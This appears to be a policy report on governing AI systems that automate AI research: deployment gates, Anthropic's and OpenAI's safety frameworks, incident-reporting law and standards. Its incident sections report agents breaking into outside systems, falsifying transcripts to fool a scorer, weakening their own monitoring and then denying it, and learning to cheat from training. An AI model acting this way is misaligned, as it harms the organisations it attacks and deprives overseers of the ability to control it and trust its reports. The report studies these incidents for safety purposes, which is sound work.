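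SAHOO's rules are closer to monitoring than to a gate, because work continues until one of them is triggered. ReSI changes nothing until a candidate passes. If a test broke and returned no result, ReSI would keep its old model, whereas SAHOO's rules would let the work continue. ReSI's arrangement is therefore better to copy for changes that are hard to reverse.

Quality rose by 18 per cent on coding and 17 per cent on mathematics, with no broken constraints. Truthfulness improved by less than 4 per cent, and the model broke constraints 170 times, more than half the time by making things up. As Sahoo and colleagues describe the rule, a cycle triggers a stop only if it satisfies none of its constraints, so a model could keep breaking one of them without being stopped.

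The paper doesn't make clear how often the rules stopped anything. Sahoo and colleagues write in one place that quality levelled off in 27.5 per cent of tasks, and in another that it did so in 91.5 per cent. They also count 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 per task, as if no task had stopped early. The list of rules is useful, but the paper gives little reason to trust the particular thresholds.

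### How Anthropic loosened its gate

Anthropic has the longest record of any company of trying to hold itself to a gate. In September 2023 it published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Before its 2026 rewrite, the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below a danger threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

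Anthropic found this harder to operate as its models improved. In October 2024, after finishing one set of tests three days late, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to hold back regardless of what competitors did.

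Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to unilaterally meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry.

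Some of Anthropic's promises to delay still stand, but they depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold for automated research and is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them before continuing. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures, which is probably the most likely situation and the one with the greatest pressure to continue. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it is not obliged to. It also expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which case it is in.

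*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This fairly answers the charge of bad faith, but it also means the original pause commitment was weaker than many readers had thought.

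In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI cautiously welcomes the change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

### Reports in place of a promise

In place of the unconditional pause, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than those already covered. Any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this threshold. Anthropic must give its reasons for continuing and explain past decisions to deploy these higher-risk models internally.

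The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether work goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the argument for continuing relies heavily on the claim that competitors would create much of the danger anyway. This exception is sensible because a company in a race would most like to believe that argument.

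Anthropic promises that, between reports, it will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model raises the risk significantly. This deadline isn't a gate, because the model is already in use and can stay in use throughout the 30 days.

Outside reviewers see a nearly complete version of a report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. A full review is required if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also require a review of all or part of any report, but that review may stay private.

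METR reviewed part of the August report on older and less favourable terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, but reviewers who know about a veto may still soften what they write.

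The reports have been more informative than some critics expected. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits to initial scepticism but now thinks the company is disclosing alarming things it did not have to disclose. The August report, for example, revealed that filters meant to stop models from helping make biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web dates the gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026. The company therefore relied for eleven months on a safeguard that was partly switched off, which shows why approval at a gate is worth little unless someone keeps checking that its conditions still hold.

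Mowshowitz also expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless at the time. Anthropic's threshold for automated research soon tested this prediction.

### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

The August report covered models up to 15 July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its models had outgrown its best tests. Anthropic said publicly that its research had accelerated by less than the factor of 2 that would meet the threshold.

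*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A Chinese report on the second version, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), adds that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build frontier models on its own without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The company was also considering a change to its policy to preserve human control.

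On 5 November METR reported that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. A day after the report, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic was now past the threshold. So well-informed people who had read the same policy disagreed about whether the company had reached the threshold.

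The threshold's wording makes it hard to apply. Anthropic had revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed level because everything else was slowing down. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The next day, in a third version of the prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, whereas the policy also counts an expected doubling of the pace of progress.

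Counting expectations is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend has already used up part of its safety margin. But nobody outside the company can check an expectation. Zinner observes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met, but a less candid company could use it to forecast very little acceleration and continue development.

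The announcement appeared in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can face serious legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus, whereas its safety policy is voluntary. Anthropic may have disclosed this decision more because of securities law than because of the policy that defined the threshold.

### What followed from meeting it

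The policy's planned response consists mainly of logging, security research, alignment assessments and reports. Some of this work started well before November. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April. On 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had compared the system with outsiders who earned rewards for getting past its biological weapons filters.

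If the next risk report covers a model past the threshold and is as heavily redacted as METR's assessment, Anthropic will have to submit it to a full outside review. Anthropic could argue that only its forecast, and no existing model, has crossed the threshold. The requirement might then not apply unless the trust asked for a review. That would be a poor outcome, because the rule is supposed to take effect early.

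In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". On 2 December it still listed the July version of the policy as current. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a framework on the pace of AI development is due by 15 January 2027, but the company had announced that plan in October, before it declared the threshold met.

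Two of Anthropic's recent measures do hold work back: the pause on general releases and the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may contribute to research on more capable ones. Neither is part of the company's planned response to the threshold, so Anthropic adopted them voluntarily and could drop them without breaking that plan. It is a good sign that the company did more than it had planned, but others cannot rely on measures that last only as long as management favours them.

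### OpenAI's later and firmer stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to some systems that never reach the public, including significant agents that only staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of experts, reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

A model at the High level generally needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. For self-improvement, however, the High level requires only stronger security, and development halts only at the Critical level. A model at the High level could therefore work on its successor as long as OpenAI protected it from theft.

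Anthropic's threshold comes earlier and leads to more disclosure, but any delay depends on what competitors do. OpenAI has promised a halt that does not depend on competitors in the same way, but it sets that halt very late and may still relax some safeguards in response to a rival. Neither company has an unconditional gate at the point where a model starts to work on its successor. At both companies, the executives responsible for commercial success also decide whether to proceed.

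### What the law says about internal use

The EU's AI Act applies mainly when a company places a model or system on the European market or puts a system into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union", which could allow regulators to cover internal deployment. The legal memorandum *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out four readings of the Act's scope that would cover models and systems a company uses only internally.

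It also examines two exceptions to the Act. One covers AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A developer might argue that an agent testing learning rate schedules clearly falls within both.

The argument is weaker than it looks because an agent that improves the training of a commercial model serves a product, so its purpose is hardly science alone. It is also odd to call a system "in development" when thousands of employees depend on it every day. The Act's preamble suggests that a company's own model may be exempt if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. Building the next commercial model seems fairly essential to providing a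 product, so a model used for that work probably would not qualify.

Location may be a bigger obstacle, because a company that does its research in California and has not yet offered the model in the EU is not obviously using it there. Once it offers the model in the EU, the company's duties include assessing serious risks from development as well as use, but by then the model may have finished its work on the successor.

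California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages the risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally, which comes close to describing a gate at internal deployment.

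The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. The public does not see them. At a speed-up factor of 2, the models make six months of progress at the old rate between quarterly summaries.

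SB 53 lets each company decide what its gate requires. If a developer fails to follow its own published framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This improves on a purely voluntary promise by making it partly enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to be vague. The strictest conditions carry the most legal risk, because a violation is much harder to prove against a developer that promised only to "consider" a delay. A legislature could remove this incentive by setting minimum conditions for internal deployment in law.

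Whoever sets the conditions, gates that rely on tests become less trustworthy as models show more signs of recognising when people are testing them.

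## Incident response when agents act without permission

A model that recognises a test can pass a gate and misbehave afterwards, and monitors miss some misbehaviour. Developers therefore also have to prepare to respond after an agent acts without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to respond to such incidents in 2026, after their agents broke into the systems of a government health agency, another AI company and several organisations that did not know anyone was running a test.

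### Incidents, near misses, bugs and misuse

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, acts without authorisation or escapes an intended restriction. Suppose the agent in the worked example adds its new learning rate schedule to the recipe for the next full training run without the approval it needs. This is an incident even if the schedule works well. If the gateway blocks the attempt, the event is a near miss. If the agent has approval but an error in its code crashes the run, the error is a bug. If a researcher in a hurry tells the agent to skip the approval, the event is misuse by a person.

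It can be hard to tell misuse from an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, commented on an AI assistant whose user wanted a place in a gym class. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user wanted the result but had not approved the means, so this was an incident. It would have been misuse if the user had asked the assistant to remove the other customer.

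A bug can also make an incident possible. During tests, Anthropic's agents broke into real companies through an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each incident by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people, rather than by damage, which is a poor guide to seriousness because it depends partly on luck. The four grades correspond to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse cases.

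Some trackers also count hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to an incident. One automated monitor listed the closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team as a hazard because losing dedicated oversight plausibly makes future incidents more likely (OECD, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026). Counting hazards is reasonable for a public database but too broad for a company's response team, which needs a particular event to act on.

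### The stages of a response

A company responding to an incident has to detect it, halt the activity, preserve the evidence, notify those affected, investigate, change the system and publish what it learned. The stages overlap, and a mistake in an early one can spoil the later ones. This happened in OpenAI's best-known case, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the trouble to May, when agents in training began to leave one another messages and reach the internet without the company's permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and security staff opened an incident the next day. The responders did not know what the other team had seen. They repaired the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July the agents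 had regained their message board and internet access, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July.

By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, on 16 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing sources, that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

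Companies that have not monitored their agents in real time can still search old records, though this is slow and easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. The review missed a set of runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

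Developers should halt a suspect activity before they are certain that an agent has acted without permission. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it first saw that Claude might have reached the internet, and confirmed the incidents a day later. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts. Staff who receive one must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is quick for people, but 700 agents each acting once every ten seconds would take 126,000 actions in that time. OpenAI eventually aims to have software shut down the most serious cases automatically.

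Preserving evidence can conflict with restoring a service. When OpenAI rebuilt the failed service in July, it also erased the agents' first message board, which held a record of what they had been doing. OpenAI handled the model behind most of the attack better by quarantining its parameters, which prevented further harm from the model but still let investigators study it.

Investigators also have to check whether the records are true. METR and Redwood Research sent three people into OpenAI to study the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, but false records mislead human readers too. An agent's own account is no more reliable. *OpenAI says its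 AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure on 20 October of two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

Notification lets victims fix the vulnerability and work out what they have lost. Its weaknesses were clearest in the Medicare case, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible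 for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", and it used an address for tip-offs from the public.

Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. The government also lost some time, though much less than OpenAI had. A telephone call telling a named official that an intrusion had already happened would probably have saved most of those nine days.

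An investigation should explain why the agents acted as they did and why nobody stopped them sooner. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the model had rewarded similar cheating. Nobody stopped the agents sooner because the warning signs from late May had not reached the people who needed them.

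If training is partly the cause, repairing the broken service is not enough, because later models may learn the same habits. OpenAI began rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or tests.

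Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation to check whether its newer models still behaved badly. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is an improvement but still far too high for a model that might find another connection left open by mistake.

### How long each stage took

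The table gives the dates that the companies, officials or reporters have made public.

| Case | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July, with first signs in May | Alert on 19 July, link made on 20 July | 21 July | Intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
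| OpenAI: German wiki | From mid-May | Some weeks before September | No date published | 4 September, by outsiders |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | No date published | Mid-October |
| OpenAI: all 19 published cases | January to 6 October | Often months later | Varies | By 16 October |
| OpenAI: weakened monitoring | No date published | No date published | No outside victim known | 20 October |
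| Anthropic: first three incidents | April or later | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | No date published | 9 September |

In most of these cases, finding the incident took longer than any later step. OpenAI took 54 days to log the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth incident, but it told the victims of the first three within three days of finding those incidents.

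OpenAI's public list of cases shows the same delay. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one of the four cases added in October, a model made a payment during a test from a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had given it. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

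SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A few days later the group had found several more affected websites, according to Fortune (2026). A developer that searches only its own records will learn less than one that also makes it easy for outsiders to report odd behaviour.

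### What the law requires

New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act each require some developers to report some incidents. The EU's reporting deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that make one reasonable to believe | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Yes, if the incident meets the definition |
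| California, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | The Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent cases a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, and the report must mention it |
| European Union | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Disputed for models the company has not put on the European market |

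New York's deadline looks five times as strict as California's, but the definitions matter more than the deadlines. Both states cover only a "critical safety incident". In California this means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and a person is injured or killed
- a catastrophic risk, such as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, actually causes harm
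- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's amended law uses nearly the same definition. Most of the 2026 incidents injured nobody, so they could meet that definition only if they involved deception. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

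Johnston may be slightly too pessimistic about two of them. The agents that falsified transcripts during the Hugging Face attack deceived part of OpenAI's testing system, and the agent that denied weakening the company's monitoring deceived OpenAI directly. But someone would still have to find that the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first. According to ABC News, OpenAI said its October cases might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A company in that position could easily conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

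The European code covers more kinds of harm but also has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either.

### The Medicare breach under each rule

OpenAI had logged the Medicare breach by 12 August at the latest. If all three rules had applied and their reporting periods had started that day, New York would have required a report by 15 August, the EU by 17 August if the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and California by 27 August. OpenAI's email on 10 September would have missed all three deadlines.

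Probably none of these duties applied. New York's had not yet taken effect. California's had, but the breach injured nobody, and OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that the agent deceived the company. The European code fits better because an agent broke into a government computer. But the computer was in Australia and the model was internal, so OpenAI could have argued that the code did not apply.

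Under the three rules, even a report made on time would have gone to officials in Albany, Sacramento and Brussels, and none of the rules requires the developer to tell the victim. Laws on personal data might not have helped either. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed.

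A 72-hour deadline would also have done little to shorten the longest delay. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia, and would still have taken 57 if it had written within three days of logging the breach. Under all three rules, the deadline runs from when the developer learns something, so companies that search their records carefully take on more duties than companies that never search, which never have a deadline to meet.

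It can also be hard to say when a company learned of an incident. At OpenAI, one team saw forbidden internet access in late May, another handled a security incident on 5 July without understanding it, and an alert on 19 July led to the discovery. New York's "reasonable belief" standard might start the clock in late May, while a developer would prefer 19 July.

A rule that worked for the Medicare case would have to cover any unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not it did damage, and require the developer to tell the owner directly. It would also have to include a duty to monitor agents or search their records regularly. Australia could write such a rule into the AI safety legislation its government plans for 2027. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure,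 and that the breach may have affected three other government systems.

The main argument against such a broad rule is that it could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Agents probe boundaries constantly, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. To limit the number of reports, the rule could require immediate reporting only when an agent gets into an outside system, and a periodic summary of near misses.

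### Were the agents rogue?

Newspapers often call these agents "rogue", which could mean several things. The agents might have pursued aims of their own, or pursued only the assigned task without regard for whom they hurt. Or people might have put them in a badly built test and told them something false about it. The remedy depends on the cause, because a company can repair a test in a day, but nobody has a reliable way to repair a model's aims.

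In July, Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, and Claude seemed to believe this. By September, the company had changed its mind and concluded that its models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that they were on the real internet. It also regretted relying on Claude's statements about what it believed.

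The change rests on both a second reading of the transcripts and experiments. During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

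Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, realised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped once it understood that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. None of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done, so their behaviour seems best described as reckless. The open connection made the attacks possible, but it does not explain why the models continued them.

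The Hugging Face attack is closer to what people usually mean by rogue. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack. They realised it was unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is hard to explain as mere eagerness to finish those tasks. Yet their shared aim was to fool the program that scored the test, which is very different from wanting power or survival. A few agents also refused to take part.

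Forlini quotes a more mundane explanation from Bengio. If a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheat, and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. This fits what OpenAI found in its training records. It also means that an agent can acquire a dangerous aim that nobody intended, and that the word "rogue" can distract from the people who designed the scoring. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* similarly stress that neither company's incidents would have happened without prompting, which is true, although nobody prompted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

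### Who should investigate

Developers have good reasons to investigate their own incidents. They hold the records, understand the systems and can start within hours, whereas an outsider might have to negotiate access first. Developers can also run experiments that require the original model, such as Anthropic's reruns.

In its first account, published within a week of finding the incidents, Anthropic put much of the blame on a faulty test and little on its models. It deserves credit for correcting this itself. But most readers could not have discovered the mistake, and a company with more to lose might have left the first version in place.

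The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows the value and limits of bringing in outsiders. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They established how many agents took part and what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, but the investigators state that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

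Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. They could therefore explain the agents' behaviour but not judge whether OpenAI should have acted on the signs from late May. The public has only OpenAI's own account on that question, in which the company admits fault.

METR has negotiated broader terms for investigating Anthropic's incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets staff share confidential information with the investigators. METR wants such work to become routine. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log all incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings.

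Aviation has a more settled arrangement for investigating accidents. After an air accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board asks the airline and the manufacturer for their engineers' help, but the board decides the probable cause and publishes the report. It does not need the airline's permission to investigate. This keeps most of the benefits of self-investigation without letting the company decide the findings. A similar arrangement could work for AI, although developers would object that their records contain valuable secrets. Aircraft makers have secrets too, and an investigator can explain why an agent misbehaved without describing how to train a better one.

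### Who gains from publication

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July is the best evidence that publishing incidents improves safety. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and found its first three incidents the day after that. The two victims it could reach by the end of the month had not known that anyone had broken into their systems. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might not have found out for a long time.

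Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, suspected a different motive and joked that Anthropic was boasting: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Announcing that a model has broken into three companies does advertise how capable the model is. But advertising cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic later published the less flattering assessment of its models' behaviour, and OpenAI admitted that it had missed early warnings.

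A better reason for doubt is that companies choose what to publish. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki case until outsiders exposed it, and then explained that it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That similarity is a reason to report the case, because a repeated failure may mean that the company has not fixed the cause.

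OpenAI responded with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September along with six new cases. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, and applies from development onwards. It is therefore much broader than the state laws, and would cover the wiki and Medicare portal incidents. But it is voluntary, so OpenAI can decide that a case does not qualify, or change the framework.

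Publishing a detailed incident report can also teach attackers what worked. Anthropic released one transcript with light redactions and withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. Other developers mostly need to know the cause, the warning signs and how long each stage took, and a company can publish these without revealing the method.

The number of incidents a company publishes is informative only when the company also publishes how many runs it searched, what it searched for and how often its search misses an incident. OpenAI's 19 cases aren't necessarily worse than Anthropic's four, because Anthropic's are all break-ins during cybersecurity tests, while OpenAI's include many kinds of lesser misconduct. A company that published none might have well-behaved agents or might never have looked for incidents.

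## Standards bodies and who checks compliance

A standard is an agreed document on how to measure, do or report something. A standard for reporting incidents could make figures such as OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four comparable. Companies can ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it, so its effect depends on who writes it, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that falls short.

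### Measurement, process and performance

A measurement standard specifies how to measure something, so that two people measuring it get the same answer. AI developers have no such standard for the speed-up factor. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 because there are several reasonable ways to analyse the same data. A standard could name the benchmarks, the baseline period and the day from which a model counts. Two evaluators would then agree on the figure, although both could still be wrong about how fast research is moving.

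A process standard lists steps that an organisation must take. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Organisations that follow it adopt a policy on AI, assess the risks and effects of their systems, make named people responsible and audit themselves regularly. A process standard might require the company in the worked example to have two people approve every change to the recipe for a full training run. The company could comply fully and still approve a harmful schedule.

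A performance standard sets a required result and lets the company choose the method. For example, it might require a company's monitor to catch at least 95 per cent of planted harmful actions. This kind of standard comes closest to measuring what outsiders want to know, but proving compliance takes a lot of testing. If the monitor catches all of 29 planted actions, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it catches at least 90 per cent of such actions. To claim a catch rate of at least 95 per cent at the same confidence level, the company needs 59 catches without a miss, and to claim at least 99 per cent it needs 299. Someone also has to standardise the planted actions, because a poor monitor will get an excellent score if the company plants obvious ones.

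Different organisations usually write a standard, certify that companies meet it and punish companies that don't. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify companies. Independent firms sell certification, and in most countries an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that those firms are competent. Governments enforce some standards through fines and bans, and customers enforce others by refusing to buy from uncertified suppliers. Without enforcement, a company that fails to meet a standard risks little more than embarrassment.

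### How long a formal standard takes

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of a joint technical committee of ISO and the IEC. Its members are national standards organisations, and each country has one vote. Companies contribute by sending experts. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it takes part.

A member proposes a new standard, and the others vote on whether to start. Experts then write a draft, and the committee comments on it, often more than once. The draft next goes to all national members for a twelve-week ballot. It passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A further ballot may follow before publication. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and members review each one at least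 every five years.

In Europe, a joint committee called CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. These have more legal force than ISO's because, once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the law. The Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the date. The Commission then proposed postponing the duties that the standards were meant to explain. Those duties now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, so the standards would have done little about AI systems that do AI research even if they had been finished on time.

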